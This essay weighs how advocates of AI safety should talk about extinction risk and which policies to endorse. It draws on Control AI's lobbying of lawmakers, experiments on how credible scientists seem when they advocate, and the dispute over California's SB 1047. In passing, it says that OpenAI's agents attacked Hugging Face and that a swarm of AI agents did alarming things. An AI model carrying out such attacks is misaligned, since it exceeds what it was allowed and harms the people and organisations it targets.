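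Control AI's campaign reached 125 signatories on 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, which compares it with eight other British campaigns. About 48.5% of politicians who hadn't already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. Control AI had about three people on this work and no contacts in Parliament when it started, yet it gained roughly 94 signatures a year. Zero Hour, which lgonza considers perhaps the closest comparison, took five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians for a climate and nature bill, or about 45 a year.

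The post's two writers belong to a group that collaborates with Control AI, and they let Control AI comment on their draft. They disclose this, but they also chose the other campaigns and judged how demanding each one's request was. The 48.5% covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting, so it would exclude anyone who ignored the email because they found the subject ridiculous.

In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, Alfour (2026) says many experts warned Control AI that it couldn't talk to politicians about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation, and advised it to talk about current issues instead. He concludes from the campaign that they "were wrong." In his experience, persuading lawmakers is the easiest step, because they naturally care about staying alive. Getting their attention and telling them about a danger most have never heard of is harder.

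One commenter on the post was unimpressed, counting only 35 members of the House of Commons, which has 650, among the 112 signatories at the time. A parliamentary motion about the harms of chatbots had attracted 33 MPs that month, so perhaps some MPs will sign almost anything critical of AI. The commenter also searched online for what five randomly chosen MPs on the list had said about AI, and found that only one had talked about superintelligence. Someone else thought lawmakers would need to be persuaded before passing a law that stops companies making a lot of money, but not before signing a vague statement.

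The wording of the statement supports these doubts. It opens with the fact that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company leaders "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. A lawmaker who doesn't believe in the risk can truthfully sign this, because those people did say it. Signatories do personally assert that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, but that is much milder than warning of extinction. On policy, they ask the government to keep a promise it had already made. The campaign therefore shows that 125 politicians were willing to sign a statement that mentions extinction, but not that they would say they fear it themselves.

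Alfour also predicted that support would snowball. García Martínez had seen something like this earlier, which fits the threshold models. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win, and after 40 or 50, existing supporters began introducing colleagues. But the campaign passed 100 signatures in December 2025, reached 112 in February and 125 in May, and still advertised "over 125" in August. Support seems to have been levelling off, perhaps because Control AI had by then switched to asking for a ban.

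Still, the staffers' prediction was clearly wrong, and some politicians at Westminster will listen to talk of extinction. Control AI raised the subject in every kind of British legislature, and politicians kept agreeing to meetings and recommending the organisation to one another.

Control AI's success with backbenchers is less reassuring for an adviser who depends on ministers. The post by lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with Control AI. A small campaign group would struggle to see ministers whatever it said, so Control AI's candour may have had nothing to do with its lack of meetings. But its success with backbenchers doesn't show that an adviser who already has access to a minister could talk about extinction without losing that access.

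Control AI's history suggests that talking about extinction wasn't enough by itself. Alfour says the group began with short campaigns on several subjects, including extinction and deepfakes, partly to get funding. It then raised money to concentrate on superintelligence and extinction, but at first it used traditional methods, with unclear results. He thinks things noticeably improved only when the group began informing lawmakers directly and asking them to act, so its success may owe more to its method than to its subject.

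The deepfake campaign also drew criticism. A commenter whom Alfour's reply calls Habryka, presumably Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, accused Control AI of exaggerating the harm from deepfakes and guessed that its real aim had been to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading and said its arguments were in a longer report. Whoever is right, Control AI was known for worrying about extinction, and its campaign on a different issue led a reader who shares that worry to conclude that it had acted in bad faith.

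### Asking lawmakers for a ban

Control AI has also asked politicians for much more than regulation. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, argues that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat and that governments must prohibit superintelligence worldwide (*Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). The British statement of 2024 therefore didn't test support for the policy he thinks necessary, but two later texts did.

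In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, and that the government refused. In Canada, Control AI asked for an international prohibition from the start. By late November, its only campaigner there had briefed more than 135 lawmakers, and more than 40 publicly supported the Canadian statement (Ishual, 2026, *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*).

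| Text | What it asks for | Support |
|---|---|---|
| British statement | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | 125 lawmakers by May 2026, of whom 93 sat at Westminster |
| British letter | A national ban on superintelligence and a push for an international agreement | More than 70 MPs and peers in September 2026 |
| Canadian statement | An international regime to prohibit superintelligence | More than 40 lawmakers by November 2026 |

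If endorsing a ban were far more damaging to a supporter than endorsing regulation, the letter to Burnham should have attracted only a handful of the 93. It attracted at least three-quarters as many people as that. The Canadian figures support the opposite conclusion. Even if every supporter there had first attended a briefing, only about 30% of those briefed had signed, compared with almost half in Britain.

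Both comparisons are imperfect. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between the British statement and the letter, and Jacob Coxon resigned in the same week as the letter, so a ban may have looked more sensible by September. The Canadian statement had been public for only about five months, and Canada's parliament differs from Britain's in many ways. Supporters are also hard to count, because Control AI's *Campaign Statement* lists one Canadian MP as signing on behalf of all Bloc Québécois MPs. All three texts combine a claim about the danger with a policy, so none of them shows whether lawmakers would sign a statement about the danger alone.

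### How wider audiences react to extinction warnings

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the common complaint that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed participants news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, reported its present harms or praised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. In every case, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

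This is good evidence against one supposed drawback of candour. The experiments were large and the researchers registered their plans in advance, but they measured opinions shortly after people read headlines. A legislator with one afternoon for AI might still spend it on extinction instead of fraud. Hoes and Gilardi also tested headlines rather than speakers, so their results don't show whether people would trust an expert less for saying the same thing.

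*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that warnings of extinction are failing with the public. It cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, which found that concern about losing control of AI had dropped from 67% to 36% in two years, although warnings had increased. The post concludes that campaigners who want public pressure should begin with something else, but it makes an exception for lawmakers and praises Control AI's work with them.

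The drop, if real, is bad news for people who hoped that repeating the warning would be enough. But the warnings didn't necessarily cause it. Millions of people began using chatbots over the same period and may have grown comfortable with them. The drop is also steep enough to raise doubts about whether similar people answered the same question in both surveys.

Downplaying the risk can put people off too. A commenter on Soares's post had noticed in comments on sceptical blogs that many people think AI safety advocates want money and attention for a tiny chance of a huge disaster. They regard this as a trick, because they have learned to ignore arguments of that form. An adviser who privately thinks the chance is 25%, but talks about "tail risks" to sound moderate, invites this suspicion. The commenter's evidence is only an impression, but it points to a drawback of understatement that cautious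 advisers seldom mention.

In September 2026, Coxon and Evan Hubinger stated the risk bluntly without proposing a detailed remedy. According to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn*, politicians from both parties responded with alarm. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said Washington had to "wake up", and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of the House. Ted Cruz pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". At the start of 2025, he had asked Elon Musk about killer robots in a tone Soares found a bit dismissive. But President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction.

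So candour didn't make these two researchers look like cranks to Congress, but they had unusual advantages. Both had worked at a leading company, and two months earlier a swarm of AI agents had done something that sounded like science fiction. An outside adviser who said the same in 2023 would probably have been taken less seriously.

Critics also attack the numbers. At a conference in Montreal that month, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called a 10% chance of extinction a "gut vibe check" and said that publishing such figures was "extremely misleading to the public". CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that he also objected to Dario Amodei's request for looser competition rules so that companies could work together on safety. He called the request a red flag and accused a few Silicon Valley companies of trying to "pull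 up the ladder behind them".

Gomez called the people who give numbers careless, but accused the people who want the policy of serving themselves. An advocate can answer the charge of carelessness by saying that the number is a personal judgement. Self-interest is a much harder charge to answer, at least for a chief executive. Gomez runs an AI company himself and has his own interest in the rules, but listeners may remember his accusation anyway.

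### Experiments on scientists who recommend policies

In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether endorsing a policy makes a scientist less credible. They gave 1,235 Americans a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of six Facebook posts by him. The posts ranged from one that only gave information to one that recommended particular policies. Participants then rated his credibility.

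Wilson was about as credible when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants as when he only reported information. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Participants' trust in climate scientists in general didn't differ significantly between the six posts.

This is a serious problem for the view that endorsing a policy always damages an advocate's credibility more than describing a danger does. Wilson lost credibility when he recommended nuclear power, but not when he recommended the other policy. Participants may have disliked nuclear power, or been surprised that a climate scientist wanted it. But they read only a single post by a stranger. A real scientist who campaigns for years might slowly acquire a reputation that one post wouldn't create.

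Lindsey Beall, Kotcher and others widened the test in *Controversy matters* (2017). They showed 2,453 American adults statements by scientists on flu, marijuana, climate change and severe weather. Each scientist either gave only information, recommended an uncontroversial solution or recommended a controversial one. Recommending a solution made the scientist more credible in some cases and less credible in one. The effect depended a lot on whether people thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

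Scientists can lose much more by taking sides in an election. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Floyd Zhang tested the effects in an experiment with more than 4,000 Americans, *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023). He told some of them about the endorsement, which greatly reduced Trump supporters' trust in *Nature* and lowered their trust in scientists in general. They also became less willing to read *Nature*'s articles about vaccines when he offered them. Biden supporters trusted the journal slightly more, if at all, and hardly anybody changed their mind about the candidates.

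The endorsement therefore persuaded almost no one and drove away readers who might have needed the information. But supporting a candidate is much more partisan than supporting a pause, and a journal is expected to be more neutral than a campaigner. The result would be most relevant to AI if a pause became one party's position. So far it hasn't, since Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the superintelligence statement and Sobel's bill has support from several British parties. In the United States, Trump's hostility to regulation could change this quickly.

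Most people don't seem to object in principle to scientists advocating policies. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025). About 83% thought scientists should communicate with the public, and 52% thought they should be more involved in making policy. 23% thought scientists should not advocate particular policies, and some of the others were undecided. People answering a general question may also imagine scientists recommending policies they already like, so their answers can't predict how they would react to a scientist who wants to close a data centre in their town.

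Behaviour can damage an advocate's credibility more than either kind of statement. In *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility* (2016), Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber found that Americans considered a climate researcher who gave advice on saving energy much less credible if they learned that he used a great deal of energy himself. Company leaders who warn about AI while building it are in a similar position, though the experiment did not involve AI. The finding suggests that when the public dismisses an executive's warning, the reason may be the executive's behaviour rather than the candour of the warning.

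### When people dislike the remedy

A policy endorsement can also make an audience doubt the danger. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this "solution aversion" in a 2014 paper of that title. In one experiment, participants read a scientific forecast that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees during the century, and a proposed response. When the response was government regulation, such as a carbon tax, 22% of Republicans agreed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it relied on the free market and green technology, 55% did. The response made no such difference among Democrats. But in another experiment, on violent burglaries, people who favoured gun control played down the problem when the proposed response was looser gun laws.

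Each of the main experiments had only 120 to 188 people, and the researchers divided them by politics and by message. The 22% and 55% therefore come from small groups, and the true difference could be much smaller. The direction is still plausible, because somebody who hates the idea of governments controlling computer chips has a motive to decide that AI is safe.

The commenter who separated the risk from the remedy compared pressing AI experts to call for a pause to pressing climate scientists to endorse degrowth, the view that rich countries should deliberately shrink their economies. The comparison implies that climate scientists did well by warning people and would have done badly by demanding something so unpopular.

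The experiments partly support this. Kotcher's fictional scientist lost no credibility by talking about climate change, and a demand for degrowth would very likely trigger the aversion that Campbell and Kay describe. But none of the researchers tested degrowth, and Kotcher's scientist also lost no credibility by demanding limits on power plants. Nor does credibility guarantee success, since an audience can trust a scientist's warning and still do nothing about it.

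British climate campaigners did achieve something by asking for a particular law. In May 2005 Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, a campaign for binding national limits on emissions, which no country had. According to lgonza's post, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs and 412 MPs signed a supporting motion. The government announced a bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in 2008. By then most people in British politics accepted that climate change was real, so the campaigners could concentrate on the remedy. Advocates of a pause can't yet rely on as much agreement about AI.

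So the comparison depends on whether a pause is more like degrowth or more like limits on power plants. For the public, it seems closer to the limits, because degrowth would take away things people already enjoy, while most proposals for a pause would let them keep the AI they already use. When the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults in 2025, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe. The institute campaigns for this, and the question didn't mention drawbacks, so real support is probably lower. Among officials who believe they are in a race with China, a pause may well be as unpopular as degrowth. The same endorsement could therefore do an advocate little harm on television but a great deal at the White House.

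An advocate can lose listeners over policy without mentioning it. People who hear that AI might kill everyone will guess what the speaker wants to do about it, and they may guess something worse than the truth. For example, an advocate who favours mandatory testing could lose a listener who assumes the goal is to shut the industry down. In that case, naming the policy should make the warning easier to believe.

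García Martínez found another reason to name a remedy. Halfway through a briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted to ask what to do about the problem, and complained of going home "very aware" but with no idea how to act. Since then she has tried to mention practical steps earlier. Her experience doesn't prove that a remedy makes people more receptive, but this listener found a warning without one less welcome.

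### Whether SB 1047 should have named extinction

The longest argument on this subject concerns SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut their models down. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Soares, who is friends with some of the people who helped draft the bill, says that it alluded to extinction only faintly, if at all.

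He had advised these friends to be much more explicit about the extinction threat and to propose rules strong enough to deal with it. One of them took the veto as proof that his advice was completely wrong, reasoning that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have become law.

Soares drew the opposite lesson. He quotes Ted Cruz saying that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance saying that it would "entrench the tech incumbents". To him, these remarks showed that politicians saw the bill as an attempt to capture an ordinary young industry, because its supporters hadn't told them that it was meant to keep everyone from dying. He describes the final bill as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports, which understates its contents. He thinks that people found such a modest demand suspicious, because anybody who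 really expected extinction would ask for more.

A critic disputed this in the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. The stored comments are unsigned, but the critic was apparently Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. He thought a more restrictive bill than SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. He couldn't see which opponents would have switched to supporting it, and thought the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against SB 1047 surely wouldn't have. He also believed that SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, even though it fell far short of what he wanted.

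Soares replied that he had meant a bill that said it addressed "a looming danger described by a variety of scientists and industry leaders" and was designed to do so, not the same bill with some frightening language and a few extra restrictions. He recalled telling the drafters that this would make the bill less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he admitted that hindsight might have distorted his memory in his favour.

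If he remembers correctly, the two men mostly agreed about how mentioning extinction would have affected the bill's chances. They disagreed about what a bill is for. Shlegeris wanted a law that reduced the risk. Soares cared more about what people learned from the bill, and thought SB 1047 had led them to believe that nobody could mention extinction and be taken seriously, and that safety reports were nearly enough. Another commenter held that the bill should have been stronger and clearer, that no such bill was politically possible, and that having no bill would have been better than having the one California got.

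The veto can't show whether Soares or the friend is right, because both of their theories predict it. If each theory gave the bill a 60% chance of a veto, for example, the veto wouldn't favour either one. Soares himself says that the evidence "didn't actually discriminate between our views". Choosing between them would require knowing what happened to a similar bill that named extinction, and there wasn't one.

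Newsom's public explanation doesn't clearly favour either side. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give people a false sense of security about smaller ones. A bill aimed openly at superintelligence would have focused even more on the largest models, so by this reasoning he would have vetoed it too. But governors don't always give their main reason, and companies had lobbied him hard.

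The friend's theory gained some support a year later, when Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator. It mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Other changes may also have mattered, since by then Newsom had received advice from a panel of experts he had appointed, and AI had improved a great deal. Neither bill was openly about extinction, so comparing them shows only what advocates lose by seeking stronger rules, not what they lose by naming the danger.

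Praise for Soares's book later surprised the friend, who said it was "slightly breaking" their picture of what was politically acceptable. The friend was still unsure whether SB 1047 should have been bolder, because candour that worked in 2025 might have failed in 2023. Shlegeris thought politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares answered that staffers had received him well as early as the summer of 2023, and that blunt advocates had since helped change opinion. Both causes operated at the same time, and nobody has found a way to separate their effects.

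### What a direct test would look like

None of these studies compares stating a belief about AI risk with endorsing an AI policy before the same audience. Hoes and Gilardi tested warnings without a speaker, Kotcher and his colleagues tested a speaker on a subject other than AI, and Control AI's statements combine the warning with a request.

A simple experiment could measure how much endorsing a policy damages an advocate's reputation, and whether it makes her warning less believable. Researchers could invent an AI scientist and show each participant one of four short interviews. In the first, she says there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. In the second and third, she repeats that estimate and adds either that governments should require safety tests or that they should agree on an international pause. In the fourth, she calls for the pause without mentioning catastrophe. Participants would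 rate her honesty and competence, say whether she should advise the government, and estimate the danger themselves. Researchers would then compare the four groups' answers.

The test would need about 1,600 participants for each interview, or 6,400 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 45% in the share who trust the advocate. Polling companies can recruit that many members of the public, but not that many legislators. Even if all 650 members of the House of Commons took part in a simple comparison of two interviews, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more.

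Control AI sincerely believes that AI could cause extinction and sincerely supports a ban, so it could learn something in its ordinary work about how lawmakers respond to each position. It could randomly ask each new lawmaker either to state the danger or to support a ban, then record who signs and who agrees to a second meeting. It would have to write a statement in which lawmakers say that they themselves think AI could cause extinction, because its British text avoids saying this.

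Policy advisers worry most that candour will lose them influence, but that loss would still be hard to measure. Officials may gradually stop calling an adviser who mentions extinction, or invite someone else to the next meeting, and they rarely explain why. An adviser who keeps quiet and stays influential doesn't learn how much influence they would have lost by being candid.

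## Whether the choice of policy to endorse is free

An advocate who has told the public that AI could kill everyone still has to decide what to ask for. Some would prefer a pause but campaign for audits or responsible scaling policies because those are more likely to succeed. Leahy and Alfour complained that such people spoke much more publicly about scaling policies than about their private belief that a saner world would have stopped. But campaigners on other subjects often settle for less, and someone who would like to ban smoking can campaign for higher tobacco taxes without deceiving anyone.

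### Why advocates may back a second-best policy

The case for letting advocates choose goes like this.

1. The reason to recommend a policy is to make good results more likely.
2. Results depend on whether governments adopt the policy and carry it out well, as well as on how good it would be in theory.
3. Advocates have limited time, money and goodwill, so campaigning for one policy leaves less for others.
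4. So an advocate may campaign for a policy they consider second best if it is more likely to succeed.

Ruth, an invented campaigner, would prefer a pause. She thinks it would cut the risk of catastrophe by 15 percentage points, but that a campaign for it would have only a 2% chance of success. Compulsory outside audits of AI companies would cut the risk by 2 points, and a campaign for them would have a 30% chance. The expected cut is therefore 0.3 points from campaigning for the pause and 0.6 points from campaigning for audits.

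Ruth can reasonably campaign for audits, although she would choose the pause if she could have either one. But the calculation doesn't oblige her to campaign for audits. If the pause had a 4% chance, the two campaigns would be equally good, and nobody can forecast politics well enough to tell 2% from 4%. The percentages also have to measure what her campaign adds to each policy's chance of passing, because campaigning for audits achieves nothing if Congress was going to require them anyway.

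A successful campaign for audits could also make a pause more or less likely. Auditors might find something that persuades governments to pause, or officials might decide that audits had solved the problem. On Ruth's figures, audits remain the better campaign unless winning them would make a later pause at least 7 percentage points less likely.

Similar arithmetic explains why advocates should divide the work. Once 50 people are campaigning for audits, one more might raise the chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points, which would cut expected risk by 0.002 points. If that person could instead raise the chance of a pause by even 0.05 points, the expected cut would be 0.0075 points, nearly four times as large.

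Coalitions also restrict the choice, because their members need a demand they can all accept. People worried about fraud and people worried about extinction can both support audits, for example. *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?*, a post by someone who wants to stop the development of unsafe superintelligence, warns that campaigners may win no support because they don't know how to compromise, or may build an alliance that achieves something superficially similar to their goal without solving the problem. Ruth's alliance would fail in the second way if it won audits that let companies choose their own inspectors.

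All of this concerns where Ruth puts her effort. She can tell people in one sentence that she would prefer a pause and still spend the rest of the year on audits, so limited time can't justify hiding her preference. She would have to argue instead that she would lose allies or votes by stating it.

### Policy views are beliefs too

If advocates owe the public their belief about the risk, they may owe it their views on policy for the same reasons. People rely on experts to learn how dangerous AI is because they can't judge the evidence themselves, and they can't easily judge whether a pause would work either. They will also have to live with whatever policy governments choose. "A pause would make us safer" is as much a belief as "AI might kill us", so anyone who says advocates must state their belief about the risk but may withhold their views on policy has to explain the difference.

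This is partly because a view on policy combines several kinds of belief. Ruth's support for a pause depends on whether researchers could use the extra time to learn how to control AI. If she is an AI researcher, people have good reason to want her opinion on this. Her support also depends on whether China would join, and her guess about that may be no better than any other newspaper reader's.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, stated a belief of the more useful kind in a blog post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This tells the public what an expert thinks would be irresponsible, but the sentence does not specify who should slow down or what law, if any, should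 require it.

Many worried people also have no settled view on policy. Ryan Greenblatt, the commenter who put the chance of doom at about 35%, wrote under Leahy and Alfour's post that working out which kind of pause would be better than well-implemented scaling policies is a "non-trivial technical problem". He thought this was a major reason people don't just call for a pause. People can't be obliged to state a view they haven't formed, though they can say that they're undecided.

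Advocates can also state an ideal without recommending it, like the commenter who would press a button to stop AGI progress. These replies show that advocates don't have to campaign for the policy they like best, but they don't fully answer the objection. An AI researcher who has concluded that a worldwide pause would greatly reduce the risk has a belief that the public needs and can't easily get elsewhere. Evading a senator's question about it would be hard to justify. Greenblatt called Leahy and Alfour's post misleading, but he agreed that it seemed good for people to state clearly what ideal policy would look like.

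### Whether scientists have a duty to advocate

Some writers go further and hold that experts ought to take part in policy debates. Nelson and Vucetich (2009), in *On Advocacy by Environmental Scientists*, reviewed the arguments in a long dispute about whether scientists who study nature should also campaign to protect it. They found serious faults in nearly all the arguments on both sides, and defended one based on citizenship. In a shortened form, it is:

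1. Good citizens have a moral duty to advocate, as well as they can, for what they are justified in thinking right.
2. Scientists have a moral duty to be good citizens.
3. Advocacy sometimes conflicts with scientific work, but seldom seriously enough to override this duty.
4. So scientists should advocate.

The first premise is the weakest, though Nelson and Vucetich call it uncontroversial. Many people think a good citizen can vote, obey the law and leave campaigning to others, and nobody can campaign on every important subject. Nelson and Vucetich accept that limited time and skill may affect which issues a scientist takes up. A malaria researcher could therefore choose not to campaign on AI, but limited time and skill are a poor excuse for somebody whose subject is AI risk.

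Nelson and Vucetich also deny that silence is neutral, because staying out of a dispute usually helps whoever has the most political power. This seems right for AI, since companies will go on building more capable systems unless somebody stops them. But Nelson and Vucetich allow neutrality under some kinds of uncertainty. They distinguish uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about a policy. In their example, the details of climate change are uncertain, but the value of getting rich countries to emit less is not. The case for pausing AI development is less clear, because people who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about whether a pause would help.

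The duty is less demanding than it sounds, because Nelson and Vucetich count assessing a policy as advocacy. A researcher who publicly compared a pause with audits and recommended neither would be advocating by their definition.

Robert Lackey, a scientist at the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, took the opposing side in *Science, Scientists, and Policy Advocacy* (2007), doubting that science could stay independent and credible for long once policy preferences became established in it. Nelson and Vucetich answer that only other scientists can judge scientific credibility, and that respected scientists such as E. O. Wilson have campaigned without losing it. In *Beyond advocacy* (2016), Garrard and colleagues also reject the idea that advocacy harms scientific credibility, and think fear of such harm impoverishes public debate. But an AI adviser mainly needs the trust of officials, who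 may judge advocacy differently than scientists do.

Nelson and Vucetich want advocates to set out their whole argument clearly and to use only arguments they believe are sound. Ruth's argument for campaigning for audits is that they would help a little and that a pause probably can't pass. If she says only that audits would help a little, she leaves out part of the argument that convinced her. She is therefore free to back audits under Nelson and Vucetich's standard, but she should admit that she would prefer a pause.

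### What a modest demand suggests about the danger

Listeners judge a danger partly by what people want done about it, which is why Soares thought SB 1047's modest requirements looked "fishy".

Suppose an official initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Ruth considers AI a grave danger. He assumes that people who do would ask for nothing stronger than audits only 10% of the time, while people with milder worries would do so 60% of the time. If Ruth asks for audits and says nothing about the danger, he should lower his estimate to about 14%. If he knew that advocates who see a grave danger often ask for whatever they can get, he might raise the 10% figure to 50%, and his estimate would fall only to about 45%.

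Ruth could therefore mislead him badly without saying anything false. She can prevent this by telling him that she thinks AI could kill everyone and that audits are only a start, so he doesn't have to guess her belief from her demand. Everybody already knows that smoking kills, so nobody takes the tobacco campaigner's request for higher taxes as a sign that cigarettes are fairly safe, but most officials know much less about AI.

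In the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares also warns that advocates who talk to an official only about bioweapons may lose credibility later. The official may be exasperated when they return the next year and say that everyone is on track to die. The advocates could explain the change by citing new evidence, but only if that evidence had actually changed their minds.

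Strong demands can also mislead. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely but calls for a ban to get attention makes the danger look greater than they believe it is.

### Limits on the choice

Advocates can choose what to campaign for, but this doesn't let them say whatever they like about it. They shouldn't present a measure as sufficient just because it is the only one that can pass. Ruth may call audits useful, or the best thing Congress could do this year, but since she doesn't believe they would solve the problem, she shouldn't imply that they would.

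A policy's name can create the same false impression. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023) supported scaling policies but said that voluntary ones were no substitute for regulation. One reader still feared that the public would hear "responsible scaling policy" as a promise that continuing to develop AI was as safe as possible. An advocate who uses the phrase should therefore add, as Christiano did, that voluntary policies are no substitute for regulation.

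Ruth also shouldn't call a pause naive or extreme when she would choose one herself. A commenter on Soares's post thought many worried people do something similar. They wish AI development would stop but don't want to promote a harmful kind of stop, so they end up telling outsiders that stopping is naive and that they prefer to continue, perhaps with safeguards. Their listeners don't learn that they would stop if they could. Ruth can honestly say, "I'd like a pause too, but I don't think we can get one." This also avoids penalising people who openly ask for one.

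Another commenter, in the Christiano thread, wrote that Yudkowsky, Soares and the campaign group PauseAI objected only to people who held back from endorsing a pause because they thought it was unlikely, not to those who thought it would be carried out badly.

When somebody asks Ruth which policy she would choose, she should answer or openly decline. If they ask whether she would like a pause and she replies, "Congress is considering audits," she is evading the question. That can mislead the listener in the same way as an evasive answer about the risk.

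### Stating the ideal and the demand together

It is harder to say whether Ruth should mention a pause when nobody asks. Christiano did so in his post, even though he was promoting scaling policies. He wrote that if the world were united around minimising catastrophic risk, it could reduce the risk significantly further with a long, well-enforced global pause, including limits on some computer hardware.

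One reader wanted this "shouted from the rooftops". Another agreed with Christiano about the pause but wanted people to shout only that the risk was real. The second reader thought many causes had suffered from "purity-testing", which requires scientists to endorse the most extreme policy because it would work in theory.

One commenter replied that saying "If this happened, it would solve the problem" isn't an endorsement, and that an advocate can put the ideal and the practical proposal in one statement. Another objected that this was a lot of nuance for the general public. The first commenter then argued more narrowly that every detailed policy statement should include the ideal, but bumper stickers didn't have to. The aim was for everyone with real influence over policy to know that many experts considered a pause ideal and doubted only whether a good one was achievable.

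The narrower proposal is sensible. Officials who read a ten-page paper on audits can handle a paragraph about a pause, and they have some claim to know what the writer would eventually like them to do. The bigger danger is that an opponent will quote only that paragraph. If this lowered the chance of audits from 30% to 25%, it would add 0.1 percentage points to the expected risk on Ruth's figures. But her openness would make up for this if it raised the chance of a pause by as little as 0.7 percentage points, because a pause would reduce the risk much more than audits would. Nobody knows whether openness would have that effect, so advocates can't assume that admitting which policy they consider ideal harms the cause.

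If an advocate states the ideal publicly, allies can also hold the advocate to it. *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?* treats a record of public commitments as harder to fake than saying "I believe in AI safety". A commenter doubted this, because politicians seem to suffer little for breaking public promises.

So in detailed policy work, it is a good habit for advocates to say what policy they would ideally want. They have a duty to say it when leaving it out would make people think they consider the smaller measure they endorse enough. Advocates who haven't settled on an ideal policy can say so instead.

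### Karnofsky's attempt to state both

*We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky 2023) is one of the fullest attempts to do this. Holden Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy and had spent months helping to get scaling policies adopted. Several people had asked him to say publicly whether he supported a pause. He began by disclosing that he was married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

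He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, at between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and in much the same way as they were then. So wide a range shows little about how worried he was, beyond committing him to a chance above 10%. He also described his ideal policy, writing that if it were all up to him, "the world would pause now". He meant a global halt, backed by regulation, to general improvements in AI, production of more of the most useful chips, and work on algorithms that would help improve AI. The pause would end only when it was clear how to go further with negligible catastrophic risk, which might take decades.

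These two statements are very close to the declaration that Leahy and Alfour wanted from people like him. But he wasn't campaigning for a pause, because he feared getting only a partial one. He thought it would probably be good if Congress, with broad public support, banned training runs larger than the current ones until science could put a limit on the risks. Even with weak enforcement and no limits on chips, he thought, such a ban would show other countries how seriously America took the threat. He thought a pause would be bad if it came by executive order, was patchily enforced, and would probably be cancelled by the next president. He described both judgements as guesses.

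He therefore backed scaling policies as a compromise, because people who found his fears ridiculous might still agree that companies should pause under certain conditions, and governments could add stricter conditions later. He wrote plainly that scaling policies were not enough and that regulation should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves. He also worried that people might mistake his lack of campaigning for opposition to a pause. He thought someone should campaign for one, partly to find out how much the public would support it.

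Karnofsky's post respects all the limits set out above, but it still drew criticism. One reader, whose own views were very close to the first half, wondered how much his financial interests explained his support for scaling policies over a pause. The question was fair, because disclosing an interest doesn't remove its influence. Readers could at least examine his reasons, and people without his family connection had reached similar conclusions.

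Another commenter thought he should be much more vocal, given his influence over Open Philanthropy's grants, and was surprised by how quiet he had been since GPT-4's release. The complaint is partly fair because few officials read long forum posts. Readers also wanted the same admissions in ARC's proposal for scaling policies, where policymakers were more likely to see them. Karnofsky later replied that the group had edited its text in that direction.

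Some critics disputed Karnofsky's view of what was feasible. One pointed to surveys suggesting that the public would support a strongly enforced global pause, and thought that moral disapproval could shut the industry down even without a law. Someone else replied that the public might support a halt to training larger models, but not the hardware limits Karnofsky wanted. A halt of more than ten years that included hardware would probably wreck the chip designer Nvidia and cost many jobs. Both may be right, because survey questions about a "pause" don't usually mention closing chip factories.

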